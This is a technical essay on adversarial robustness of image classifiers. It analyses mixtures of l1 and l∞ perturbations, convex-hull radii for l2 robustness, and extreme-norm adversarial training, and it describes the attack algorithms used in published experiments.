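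Convexity is a weaker requirement than linearity, but only slightly when there are two labels, because the regions for both labels can be convex only if the boundary between them is flat. Suppose a classifier answers "+1" inside a disc and "−1" outside it. The disc is convex, so mixing perturbations can't help an attacker change the label of an input inside it. Mixing might help against an input outside, because a straight line between two points outside the disc can pass through it.

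If βr₁ + (1−β)r₂ fools the classifier while r₁ and r₂ both fail at full strength, then the straight line between two correctly classified images passes through a misclassified one. The region of correct classification therefore can't be convex, and the tester knows where convexity fails. But a non-convex region doesn't guarantee that such a mixture exists, because its dents may lie outside the affine set or where one of the two balls already reaches.

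### Nearly linear models

Tramèr and Boneh remark that their proof extends to models that are linear within the two balls around each image. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because the affine set includes points outside both balls, where the condition doesn't restrict the model. In the two-value example, a score could be linear on the eight-pointed star formed by the square and the diamond and still drop below zero at (2.5, 1), in the notch between two tips, so the model has to be linear on the whole octagon.

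The remark holds in a slightly different form for networks built from rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero. These networks divide the input space into many regions and compute a linear function on each. Croce and Hein explain that the regions are polytopes, solids with flat faces, and are therefore convex. If both balls fit inside a single region, the affine set does too.

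Mixing perturbation types gives an attacker only a limited advantage against an approximately linear model. Suppose the margin stays within τ of some linear function over the whole affine set. No mixture lowers that linear function more than the best single-type perturbation does. The real margin can be up to τ below the linear function at the mixture and up to τ above it at the single-type perturbation, so mixing lowers the margin by at most 2τ more than the union does. An image whose margin stays above 2τ under every attack in the union is therefore safe from mixtures.

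### Pixel limits can break the equality

Claim 3 places no limit on pixel values. If they are limited only in the final image, mixing can help the attacker even against a linear classifier.

For example, a classifier might give weight 1 to six of the colour values in a completely black CIFAR-10 image and weight 0.064 to the other 3,066. The attacker wants to raise the score within the standard budgets, ε∞ = 8/255 and ε1 = 12.

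| Attack | Gain from the six heavy values | Gain from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 at full strength | 6.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| l∞ at full strength | 0.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Half of each, limit on the final image | 6.0 | 3.1 | 9.1 |

The full-strength l1 attacker raises the six heavy values to 1 with half its budget and can use the rest only on light values. In the mixture, the half-sized l1 budget is exactly enough to raise the heavy values to 1, and the l∞ noise changes all the others. At full strength, the l1 part of this mixture would raise the six values to about 2, which is outside the valid range for an image, so a union attacker can't use it. If both parts had to be valid images before mixing, the averaging argument would apply again and the mixture would gain at most 6.4.

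A tester who finds a successful mixture therefore has to check its two parts separately. If r₁ and r₂ both give valid images at full strength and neither fools the model, the region of correct classification is not convex. If either one leaves the valid pixel range, the pixel limit may explain why the mixture succeeded.

### A task where the union is too weak a test

The counterexample for non-linear classifiers uses the artificial task from the first section. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues introduced it in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) to study the conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature x₀ usually equals y, and d weak Gaussian features with mean yη are informative only together. They prove that if x₀ equals y 95% of the time, any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19%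 accuracy against an l∞ attacker who can shift each weak feature by 2η.

Tramèr and Boneh's impossibility result (Theorem 1) adds an l1 attacker with a budget of 2, enough to change x₀ from 1 to −1. When the l∞ attacker subtracts 2η from each weak feature of an input with label +1, the strong feature still looks like that of a +1 input, but the weak features look like those of a −1 input. When the l1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input with label −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, and any answer is right for only one of them. The same holds with the labels exchanged. A classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add to 100%, and its average error is at least one half.

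*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) develops a general method from the same idea. If an attacker can make two examples from opposite classes indistinguishable, no classifier can label both correctly.

With the budgets of Theorem 1, the union alone reduces every classifier to guessing, so a mixture cannot do more damage. In Theorem 11, Tramèr and Boneh choose budgets for which a classifier can resist the union. They set η = 2/√d, let x₀ match the label 97.7% of the time, and use at least 200 weak features. The l∞ budget falls from 2η to 1.5η, while the l1 budget rises from 2 to 3. The smaller l∞ budget gives the classifier a chance because the attacker can now shift the mean of the weak features only from η to −η/2, which points to the wrong label but half as strongly as a genuine example of that label would.

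Their classifier is

$$g(x) = \mathrm{sign}\big(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0) + s\big), \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{2}{\sqrt d}\, x_i$$

The strong feature contributes +3 or −3, and the weak features contribute the sum s. For an input with label +1, each of the d terms in s has mean (2/√d)(2/√d) = 4/d and variance 4/d, so s is Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The classifier is right on about 99% of clean inputs.

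A typical input with label +1 has x₀ = 1 and s = 4. With 200 weak features, the attacks change its score as follows.

| Attack | Vote from x₀ | Weak sum s | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | 4 | 7 | correct |
| l∞ at full strength | +3 | −2 | 1 | correct |
| l1 at full strength | −3 | 3.7 | 0.7 | correct |
| Two-thirds l∞, one-third l1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | wrong |

Neither attacker alone makes the model misclassify the input. The l∞ attacker lowers s by 6 but can't flip x₀, because ε∞ is only about 0.21. The l1 attacker flips x₀ but has little effect on s, because each unit of l1 budget lowers s by only 2/√d, or 0.14.

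Setting β = 2/3 gives the attacker an l∞ budget of η and an l1 budget of 1. The attacker uses the l∞ budget to shift every weak feature by η, bringing its mean to zero, and the l1 budget to move x₀ to zero. Whatever the label was, the input now has x₀ = 0 and weak features drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0, so it contains no information about the label and no classifier can be right more than half the time.

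The attacker can do even better against g itself. The attack above leaves some l∞ noise unused on x₀, and using it to shift x₀ slightly past zero turns that feature's vote to −3. The classifier is then right only if s was above 7 before the attack, which is true for 6.7% of inputs with a correct strong feature, so its error rate is over 93%.

Erasing evidence takes a smaller perturbation than reversing it. Erasing the weak features takes η, two-thirds of the l∞ budget of 1.5η, and erasing the strong one takes 1, a third of the l1 budget of 3. These shares add up to one whole budget, so an affine attacker can erase both kinds of evidence. A union attacker can perturb one kind more but has to leave the other nearly intact, and a suitable classifier can use whichever kind survives.

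Plotting x₀ against s shows that the region where the classifier is right is not convex. For label +1, the classifier is right where x₀ is positive and s is above −3, and where x₀ is negative and s is above 3. The full l∞ attack moves the typical input from (1, 4) to (1, −2), and an l1 attack that uses its whole budget on x₀ moves it from (1, 4) to (−2, 4). The classifier is right at both end points, with a score of 1. But the straight line between them passes through (0, 0), the uninformative point that the mixture reaches, and just beyond it, where x₀ is negative, the score falls to about −3.

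### Why the classifier has to be non-linear

By Claim 3, a linear classifier that resisted the union on this task would also resist the mixtures. No classifier resists the mixtures here, so no linear classifier resists the union.

Replacing the vote 3 sign(x₀) with a linear term cx₀ gives the typical input a score of c + 4. The l∞ attack lowers this by at least 6, so the score stays positive only if c is greater than 2. The l1 attack can use all 3 units on x₀ and lower the score by 3c, so the score stays positive only if c is less than 2. No value of c meets both conditions. At c = 2, both attacks bring the typical score to zero or below, and the classifier is right at most half the time.

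The sign function removes this conflict by capping the drop in the vote at 6, however far the l1 attacker pushes x₀. The attacker can only use the rest of the budget on weak features, where it has almost no effect. But the sign function also makes the score fall abruptly when x₀ crosses zero, and the mixture needs only enough l1 budget to move x₀ across that point.

### Checking the 35% figure

Theorem 11 states that g has a union error of at most 35% for every d ≥ 200. The proof contains a small mistake. It assumes that the l1 attacker uses 2 units to move x₀ from 1 to −1, which leaves 1 unit for the weak features. But the classifier uses only the sign of x₀, so the attacker can change that sign with just over 1 unit and have almost 2 left for the weak features.

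With 2 units left, the l1 attacker lowers s by 4/√d instead of 2/√d. An input with a correct strong feature then survives the union if s is above 3 + 4/√d. It survives the l∞ attack if s is above 3, so that attack adds no condition. With 200 weak features, the union threshold is 3.28. Since s has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, it exceeds this threshold with probability 0.640, compared with 0.666 for the original threshold of 3.14.

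| Calculation for d = 200 | s must exceed | Accuracy under the union | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping x₀ costs 2, as in the proof | 3.14 | 0.977 × 0.666 = 65.1% | 34.9% |
| Flipping x₀ costs just over 1 | 3.28 | 0.977 × 0.640 = 62.5% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the vote reduced from 3 to 2.86 | 3.14 | 0.977 × 0.666 = 65.1% | 34.9% |

So the classifier as written has an error of about 37.5% at d = 200. The error falls as d grows, because each unit of l1 budget has less effect on s. It reaches 35% at roughly d = 740 and approaches 32.4% in the limit.

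A slight change to the classifier restores the original figure. With a vote of v instead of 3, the l∞ attack requires s to exceed 6 − v, and the l1 attack requires it to exceed v + 4/√d. The two thresholds are equal when v = 3 − 2/√d, which is 2.86 for d = 200, and both are then 3 + 2/√d, the threshold in the original proof. The theorem therefore holds as stated for the modified classifier. Even the uncorrected classifier would support its conclusion, since its error of 37.5% under the union is well below the 50% that mixtures cause for every classifier.

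### How close real networks come to the convex case

Another of Tramèr and Boneh's NeurIPS reviewers observed that the conflict between perturbation types seemed weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and doubted that the toy task was enough to explain adversarial examples. Theorem 11 proves that union robustness doesn't imply affine robustness in general. How much the difference matters for a trained network depends on the shape of its decision boundary.

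Regions of correct classification in real networks are not convex. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) averaged, with random weights, photographs that an ImageNet network had given the same label. An average of two photographs kept the label about 80% of the time, but an average of five or more usually lost it. But different photographs are much further apart than an image and its perturbed copy, so this experiment reveals little about the small neighbourhood where affine attacks operate.

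Measurements of curvature near individual images are more relevant. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Fawzi and colleagues found the nearest point on the decision boundary and measured its curvature there. In two small networks, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. Those few directions mattered for security because adversarial perturbations lay along them far more than random noise did.

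Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, made similar measurements on larger CIFAR-10 networks, some of them adversarially trained. At every point they measured, the boundary curved inwards in some directions and outwards in others. A convex region can't have such a boundary, so the guarantee for convex regions doesn't strictly apply to these networks. But they also found that adversarial training makes the boundary considerably flatter, both near adversarial examples and between ordinary test images.

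Multi-norm defences usually rely on adversarial training, so these results suggest that mixing l∞ and l1 noise can make attacks on them more effective, but perhaps not by much. Tramèr and Boneh's experiment fits this, since their CIFAR-10 network lost about three percentage points of accuracy when they replaced the union with mixtures. The curvature measurements support this only indirectly, because Paiton and colleagues looked for boundary points that are close in l2 distance. The corners of the l∞ and l1 balls lie in other directions and are often further away. For example, changing every colour value by the standard l∞ budget of 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the usual l2 budget. A boundary that is nearly flat close to the image may therefore still bend before the attacker reaches those corners.

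## Does robustness to the l1 and l∞ norms cover the norms between them?

Robustness to the l1 and l∞ norms covers the norms between them only up to a certain perturbation size. With the standard CIFAR-10 budgets of ε∞ = 8/255 and ε1 = 12, a linear classifier that resists l1 and l∞ attacks also resists every l2 perturbation of size up to 0.614. For an arbitrary classifier, the same two guarantees cover l2 perturbations only up to 0.218. The usual l2 test has a budget of 0.5, which lies between these figures. Testers who include an l2 attack in the union therefore already try some perturbations that are in the affine set but in neither the l1 ball nor the l∞ ball.

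For any p ≥ 1, the lp norm of a perturbation r is

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |r_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The lp norm is the l1 norm at p = 1 and the l2 norm at p = 2, and it approaches the l∞ norm as p grows. In their 2019 paper on provable robustness, Croce and Hein worked out the largest lp ball that fits inside the union of an l1 ball of radius ε1 and an l∞ ball of radius ε∞, and the largest that fits inside the convex hull of that union. They assume that ε1 lies between ε∞ and dε∞, where d is the number of values in the input, because outside that range one ball contains the other.

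### The largest ball inside the union

Their Proposition 3.1 gives the radius for the union:

$$\left(\varepsilon_\infty^p + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\right)^{1/p}$$

A perturbation outside both balls needs at least one change larger than ε∞ and a total change larger than ε1. Its lp norm is smallest when one value changes by barely more than ε∞ and the remaining ε1 − ε∞ is spread evenly over the other d − 1 values, because an even spread has the smallest lp norm for a fixed total. The formula above gives the norm of this perturbation.

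On CIFAR-10, the smallest such perturbation changes one colour value by 8 steps out of 255 and the other 3,071 by about one step each. Its l2 norm is 0.218. The l1 ball alone contains an l2 ball of radius ε1/√d, or 0.217, so adding the l∞ guarantee barely increases the l2 radius.

This faint perturbation is just outside both balls but well inside the affine set. Under the largest-entries test, the sum of its 382 largest changes plus half of the next can be at most 12, and it is only 1.5. An affine attacker could produce the perturbation with about an eighth of the budget.

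### The largest ball inside the hull

Theorem 3.1 gives the radius for the convex hull:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. The formula follows quickly from the largest-entries test, which gives weight 1 to the m largest changes, weight α to the next and weight zero to the rest, and requires the weighted sum to be at most ε1. By Hölder's inequality, that sum is at most the lq norm of the weights times the lp norm of r. The lq norm of the weights is (m + α^q)^{1/q}, and m equals ε1/ε∞ − α. Any perturbation with an lp norm within the radius therefore passes the test. No larger ball fits, because for some perturbations Hölder's inequality is an equality.

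For p = 2 and the standard budgets, Croce and Hein's formula gives a radius of 12/√382.25 = 0.6138, though their 2022 paper on fine-tuning prints 0.6178 for this example. When ε1/ε∞ is a whole number, the formula simplifies to √(ε1ε∞), which is a good approximation otherwise.

| Setting | ε∞ | ε1 | l2 radius in the union | l2 radius in the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values (the octagon) | 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 2.68 |
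| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 12 | 0.218 | 0.614 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 4/255 | 255 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

The hull radius doesn't depend on d, the number of values in the image, but the union radius shrinks as d grows. Croce and Hein show that the ratio of the hull radius to the union radius is largest when ε1/ε∞ is about √d. The ratio is then about 3.8 for an MNIST digit (784 pixels) and 5.3 for a CIFAR-10 image.

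### Where l2 attacks land

Every l2 perturbation of size 0.5 is in the hull for the standard budgets. If an image is still classified correctly under the worst l1 and l∞ perturbations but not under an l2 perturbation of that size, then the l2 perturbation is a successful mixture of l1 and l∞ perturbations. Ignoring pixel limits, the region of correct classification around that image can't be convex.

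In practice, l2 attacks reach the part of the hull outside both balls. Croce and Hein attacked ordinarily trained networks and checked whether the perturbations lay inside the l1 and l∞ balls. For CIFAR-10 they used smaller budgets, ε1 = 2, ε2 = 0.1 and ε∞ = 2/255, for which the hull radius is 0.125. None of the l2 perturbations were inside the l1 ball and 16% were inside the l∞ ball, so at least 84% were outside both. On a dataset of German traffic signs, at least 99.7% were outside both. On MNIST, every l2 perturbation was inside the l∞ ball, so the l2 test added no mixtures.

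### Training on the two extremes only

If robustness to l1 and l∞ attacks is enough for a classifier to resist l2 attacks, training can leave out l2 attacks. Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2022, is based on this idea. The theorem gives a guarantee only for linear classifiers, but they conjectured that it would hold approximately for networks of rectified linear units, which are piecewise linear. They recommend E-AT when the hull radius is larger than the l2 budget.

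For each batch of images, E-AT runs either the l1 attack or the l∞ attack. It picks the attack at random, with probabilities that follow the network's recent errors:

$$P(\text{train on } l_p) = \frac{\mathrm{rerr}_p}{\mathrm{rerr}_1+\mathrm{rerr}_\infty}, \qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}$$

Here rerr_p is a running average of the error rate on the batches that received the lp attack, and it restarts every epoch (one pass through the training data). If an l∞-trained network misclassifies 92% of images under l1 and 52% under l∞, about 64% of the batches would receive the l1 attack. The adaptive rule matters mostly when fine-tuning an existing network for only a few epochs. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, choosing the two attacks with equal probability gave the same union accuracy as the adaptive rule, 42.4%.

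Each batch gets only one attack, so an epoch took 160 seconds, about a third of the time the "max" strategy needs for all three norms. The "max" network's union accuracy was less than two points higher.

Under the l2 attack with ε2 = 0.5, the E-AT network classified 66.4% of images correctly, compared with 68.7% for a network trained on l2 attacks and 66.0% for the "max" network. But the networks trained on only l1 or only l∞ attacks reached 64.9% and 59.7%, although geometry guarantees their robustness only up to l2 radii of 0.217 and 0.031, respectively. Trained networks evidently resist l2 attacks well beyond the guaranteed radii, so the E-AT figure is weak evidence for the hull argument.

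ImageNet is a harder test, because l∞ training alone leaves a network weak under l2. Croce and Hein fine-tuned copies of an l∞-trained ResNet-50 for one epoch against different attacks. They set ε2 = 2, almost exactly the hull radius.

| Attack used in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under l2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62.9 | 17.7 |
| l1 | 57.7 | 37.6 |
| l2 | 62.9 | 41.5 |
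| l1, l2 or l∞, at random | 59.4 | 38.8 |
| l1 or l∞ (E-AT) | 58.0 | 41.1 |

E-AT came within half a point of fine-tuning on l2, without training on any l2 attacks. It also did better than fine-tuning on l1 alone, although l1 again accounts for most of the gain.

Croce and Hein also recorded which attack produced the highest loss during "max" training. It was usually l∞ and sometimes l1, but almost never l2. The first-order calculation used earlier for l∞ and l1 explains why. If g is the gradient of the loss, those two attackers gain about ε∞‖g‖₁ and ε1‖g‖∞, the l2 attacker gains about ε2‖g‖₂, and

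$$\max(\varepsilon_\infty\|g\|_1,\ \varepsilon_1\|g\|_\infty) \;\ge\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty\,\|g\|_1\|g\|_\infty} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}\;\|g\|_2$$

The first step holds because the larger of two numbers is at least their geometric mean. The second holds because the sum of the squared entries of g is at most the largest absolute entry times the sum of the absolute entries. With the standard budgets, the better of the l1 and l∞ attacks therefore gains at least 1.2 times as much as the l2 attack, whatever the gradient is. An l2 attack can gain more than both only where the loss curves enough to make this linear approximation inaccurate.

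### Changing the budgets but not their product

The hull radius is close to √(ε1ε∞), so doubling one budget and halving the other leaves it almost unchanged but changes the union radius a great deal. Croce and Hein used this difference to test which radius better describes a trained network. They fine-tuned the same l∞-trained ResNet-18 for three epochs with E-AT, using several pairs of budgets with a constant product. The table gives the standard pair and the pairs at the two ends of their range.

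| ε∞ | ε1 | l2 radius in the union | l2 radius in the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 8/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 4/255 | 24 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

They then attacked each network with FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. The sizes of these perturbations give a curve of the network's accuracy across all l2 budgets. The curves were similar for all pairs, but they should have differed widely if l2 robustness depended on the union radius, which more than triples across the range. The networks with small ε1 did slightly worse, which Croce and Hein attribute to these networks' lower accuracy on clean images. They conclude that the theorem for linear classifiers also holds empirically for deep networks.

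The experiment is evidence against using the union radius as a guide to l2 robustness. It is weaker evidence for the hull, because Croce and Hein didn't vary the product, and the curves would also be similar if l2 robustness hardly depended on the budgets. All the networks also started from the same point and had only three epochs to move away from it.

### Later evidence

Jiang and Singh (2024) supply part of the missing comparison in *RAMP*. As a baseline for their own multi-norm defence, they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch with E-AT at many budgets. The table arranges their results by hull radius, with the l2 attack always at ε2 = 0.5.

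| ε∞ | ε1 | Union radius | Hull radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under l2 (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 87.2 | 64.1 | 23.1 |
| 4/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 86.8 | 66.4 | 20.4 |
| 8/255 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 85.5 | 67.9 | 17.6 |
| 8/255 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 84.6 | 67.7 | 16.9 |
| 8/255 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 81.9 | 66.9 | 15.0 |
| 8/255 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 81.0 | 65.8 | 15.2 |
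| 12/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 13.5 |
| 16/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 69.4 | 58.7 | 10.7 |

The number of points lost to the l2 attack falls fairly steadily as the hull radius grows. The union radius predicts this loss poorly. In the four rows with ε1 = 12, it stays at 0.22 while the loss falls from 23.1 points to 10.7. Part of this fall is probably because training against larger perturbations lowers clean accuracy, and the first images a network starts to misclassify are likely to be the fragile ones on which an l2 attack would have succeeded anyway.

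Two pairs of rows have equal hull radii, and within each pair the l2 accuracies differ by less than two points (66.4% and 67.9% in one, 65.8% and 64.0% in the other). This agrees with the constant-product experiment. But l2 accuracy stays between 64% and 68% for every hull radius from 0.31 to 0.75, so networks with quite different products also have similar accuracies at this l2 budget.

Union accuracy gives a more direct check. If a linear classifier gets an image right under both the l1 and l∞ attacks, it should also get it right under any l2 attack within the hull radius, so adding that l2 attack should not lower union accuracy. Jiang and Singh trained four E-AT networks with the standard ε∞ and ε1 and tested each at a different l2 budget.

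| ε2 | Accuracy under l2 (%) | Union accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.6 | 40.5 |
| 0.75 | 57.6 | 40.5 |
| 1.0 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
| 1.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Union accuracy barely changes up to ε2 = 1.0, so the l2 attack succeeds on almost no images that withstand the other two attacks. The theorem would lead us to expect this up to the hull radius of 0.614, but the network stays robust to at least 1.6 times that radius, with no change at 0.614 itself. Somewhere before 1.5, the l2 attack becomes the most damaging of the three. At 1.5, leaving l2 out of training clearly reduces robustness to it. A "max" network, which trains on l2, keeps 35.7% accuracy under the l2 attack, ten points more than E-AT, which does not.

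Other experiments also suggest that the hull radius is a rough guide, not a threshold. With ε∞ = 2/255, an l2 budget of 0.5 is again 1.6 times the hull radius, and Jiang and Singh's E-AT network does slightly better under l2 than their "max" network (64.1% to 63.6%). On MNIST, E-AT falls behind at a smaller multiple of the hull radius. Croce and Hein tested at ε2 = 2, where the hull radius is about 1.7, and E-AT averaged 56.4% under l2, against 65.7% for a method that also trains on l2 attacks. They say this is what one would expect from their geometric analysis, though the E-AT results varied by several points between runs.

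Some later work applies the theorem more widely than its proof allows. Wang, Li and Hero (2024), in *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-lp Attacks*, state it for any piecewise affine classifier and train only on l1 and l∞. The radius formula depends only on the l1 and l∞ balls, so it holds for any classifier. But it implies robustness only if the classifier is correct throughout the hull of the two balls, and a piecewise affine classifier may not be. They also test at ε2 = 1, which is outside the hull, so an l2 failure in their experiments need not be a mixture within the affine budget. The same applies to both sets of l∞, l2 and l1 budgets in *S2O*, which are (2/255, 0.5, 12), with a hull radius of 0.31, and (8/255, 1.5, 12), with a hull radius of 0.61.

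Theorem 3.1 covers norms that these experiments leave out. For p = 1.5 and the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, the radius is 0.83 in the union and 1.65 in the hull. An l1.5 attack on an E-AT network with a budget between those figures would be a new test. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, note that most attacks use only p = 1, 2 or ∞. They ran attacks with p from 1 to 2, but their aim was to measure how sparse and smooth the perturbations were, and their robust networks were trained on values of p from that whole range.

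### Mixtures that an l2 test cannot find

An l2 attack at ε2 = 0.5 covers only part of the affine set. The largest l2 ball in the hull has radius 0.614, so a perturbation of size 0.5 uses no more than about 81% of the affine budget. The earlier half-and-half mixture, which changes twelve values heavily, uses the whole budget and has an l2 norm of about 2, four times the l2 attack's limit.

Raising ε2 to the hull radius would not help much. At that radius, the l2 ball touches the hull's boundary at perturbations that change 382 values by about 8 steps each and one more by about 4. These exceed the l1 and l∞ budgets by less than 0.1%, so mixing adds almost nothing there. The l2 attack also maximises loss at a given l2 norm, and this objective does not favour combining a few large changes with faint noise everywhere else.

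Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task shows how much such a test can miss. With 200 weak features, the budgets of Theorem 11 give a hull radius of 0.80. An l2 attacker with that budget can't flip the strong feature and can lower the weak sum s by at most 1.6, so their classifier g gets about 98% of inputs right under the strongest l2 attack that fits inside the hull. The mixture that makes g misclassify more than 93% of inputs has an l2 norm of about 2.2.

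## How are affine attacks run, and how much accuracy did trained models lose?

Tramèr and Boneh ran affine attacks on three trained networks, and each classified fewer images correctly than it had under the union. Mixing l∞ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by 21.2 percentage points on MNIST and 9.7 on CIFAR-10, while mixing l∞ noise with l1 noise lowered it by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10. The 3.1-point drop is small enough that it may come from the way the attacks search for perturbations.

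### The sparse l1 step

An attack that mixes l∞ and l1 noise needs a good l1 attack as one of its parts. Tramèr and Boneh use Sparse l1 Descent (SLIDE), their faster version of PGD for l1, which changes every value whose gradient is among the largest:

```
r ← 0
repeat k times:
    g ← gradient of the loss at x + r
    e_i ← sign(g_i) if |g_i| is at or above the q-th percentile of |g|, otherwise 0
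    r ← r + γ · e / ‖e‖₁
    r ← nearest point to r in the l1 ball of radius ε
return x + r
```

The parameter q sets how sparse each step is. Dividing by ‖e‖₁ gives every step the same l1 length γ, however many values it changes. In Tramèr and Boneh's released code, the CIFAR-10 test settings use q = 99, so each step changes the top 1% of values, about 31 out of 3,072. The step length is 2 on the 0-to-1 colour scale, so each of those values changes by about 16/255. PGD would put the whole step into one value, even though a value can't change by more than 1.

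The projection in the last line of the loop shrinks every change by the same amount, setting to zero any change smaller than that amount, so that the sizes of the remaining changes add up to ε. With ε = 3, for example, (3, 1, 0.5) becomes (2.5, 0.5, 0).

On undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, SLIDE with a well-chosen q reached a much higher loss than PGD. It also nearly matched EAD, a slower l1 attack that solves a separate optimisation problem for each image. The CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both l∞ and l1 noise kept 63.1% accuracy under SLIDE and 63.0% under EAD. Training with a fixed q failed because the network overfitted to perturbations of that sparsity, so Tramèr and Boneh drew q at random between 80 and 99.5 for each attack during training.

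### Updating two perturbations in turn

To mix l∞ and l1 noise, the attack keeps two perturbations, r₁ and r₂, and improves them alternately. The released code does this as follows:

1. Draw a mixing weight β.
2. Start r₁ at a random point in the l∞ ball of radius βε∞, and r₂ at a random point with l1 norm (1−β)ε1.
3. Compute the gradient at x + r₁ + r₂ and update only r₁, with a sign step that keeps every entry within βε∞.
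4. Compute the gradient again at the new image and update only r₂, with a SLIDE step and a projection onto the l1 ball of radius (1−β)ε1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each perturbation has had k updates.

Both gradients come from the combined image, so each perturbation can adapt to the other. If the l∞ noise has already weakened one feature of a ship, the next l1 step can target a feature the network still relies on. Computing the two perturbations separately and then adding them would miss this interaction. The combined attack takes 2k gradient computations, twice as many as either attack alone.

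The l∞ step shrinks in proportion to β, but the l1 step has a fixed length. On CIFAR-10, this length is about a quarter of the full l1 budget of 2000/255 (7.84). If a mixture leaves only a tenth of the budget for l1, a single SLIDE step is about two and a half times that allowance, and the projection must pull it back. The search is therefore coarser for mixtures with a small l1 part.

Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 code also mistakenly clips the starting image to the range 0 to 1. Its colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attack computes its first gradient on a nearly black image. Later steps use the correct range. The single-type attacks run through the same function, so this error can't explain a difference between them and the mixtures.

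### How the attack chooses β

The definition lets the attacker pick the best β for each image, but the 2019 paper doesn't explain how the attack finds it. By default, the code draws β uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each image and each restart, though a user can instead fix β for all images. The code never adjusts β during an attack. It keeps a result that fools the network or, if none does, the one with the highest loss.

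Random draws work well if a wide range of β succeeds. In the artificial task with 200 weak features, any mixture that gives the l∞ noise between about 13% and 72% of the budget fools the classifier on a typical input. A single random draw falls in that range 59% of the time, and five draws all miss it only about once in 85 attempts. But if only values of β within a range of width 0.05 fool a real network, twenty random draws all miss that range 36% of the time. The measured affine accuracy is therefore an upper limit, and a more careful search over β could lower it.

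### Adding noise to rotated and shifted images

The attack that mixes l∞ noise with rotations and shifts can't alternate in the same way, because Tramèr and Boneh choose the rotation by trying many of them instead of following a gradient. Their full RT budget allows shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. The mixed attack scales both limits by β, picks random transformations within them, runs an l∞ attack with budget (1−β)ε∞ for each one, and keeps the worst result for the model. With β = ⅓ on MNIST, the attacker can shift a digit by up to 1 pixel, rotate it by up to 10 degrees and change each pixel by up to 0.2.

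When RT is tested alone, the code can try every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, because each of the 775 combinations needs only one pass through the network. In a mixed attack, each combination needs its own l∞ attack. At 100 steps per attack, the full grid would take 77,500 gradient computations per image for a single β, which is probably why the mixed attack samples transformations at random.

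The code adds the noise to the original image and then rotates the result, but it computes the gradients through the rotation, so the noise is still tailored to the rotated image. This order slightly restricts the attacker, because rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black corners that the noise can't reach, and the interpolation between pixels blurs fine noise. Adding the noise after the rotation would avoid both limits.

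### Searching the convex hull directly

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm can also find l∞ and l1 mixtures by searching the affine set directly. It builds a point in a convex set as a weighted average of the set's corners. At each step, it finds the corner that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it.

For the affine set this corner is easy to find. A linear function reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner of one of the two balls, as Croce and Hein point out. If g is the gradient and j the colour value where it is largest in absolute terms, the step is

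$$s = \begin{cases} \varepsilon_\infty\,\mathrm{sign}(g) & \text{if } \varepsilon_\infty\|g\|_1 \ge \varepsilon_1\|g\|_\infty \\ \varepsilon_1\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\,e_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad r \leftarrow (1-\gamma_t)\,r + \gamma_t\, s$$

where e_j changes only value j, by 1, and γ_t is the step size. With Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 budgets, the algorithm picks an l∞ corner whenever the absolute gradient entries add up to at least 500 times the largest one.

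The attacker wouldn't have to choose β in advance. For example, if r ends up as an equal average of three l∞ corners and one l1 corner, β is ¾. The algorithm needs no projection onto the hull, since an average of points in the hull stays inside it. Pixel limits would complicate this, because a full l1 corner changes one colour value by 7.84, far more than the valid range allows. The attacker would have to give such a corner a small weight or spread the l1 change over several values.

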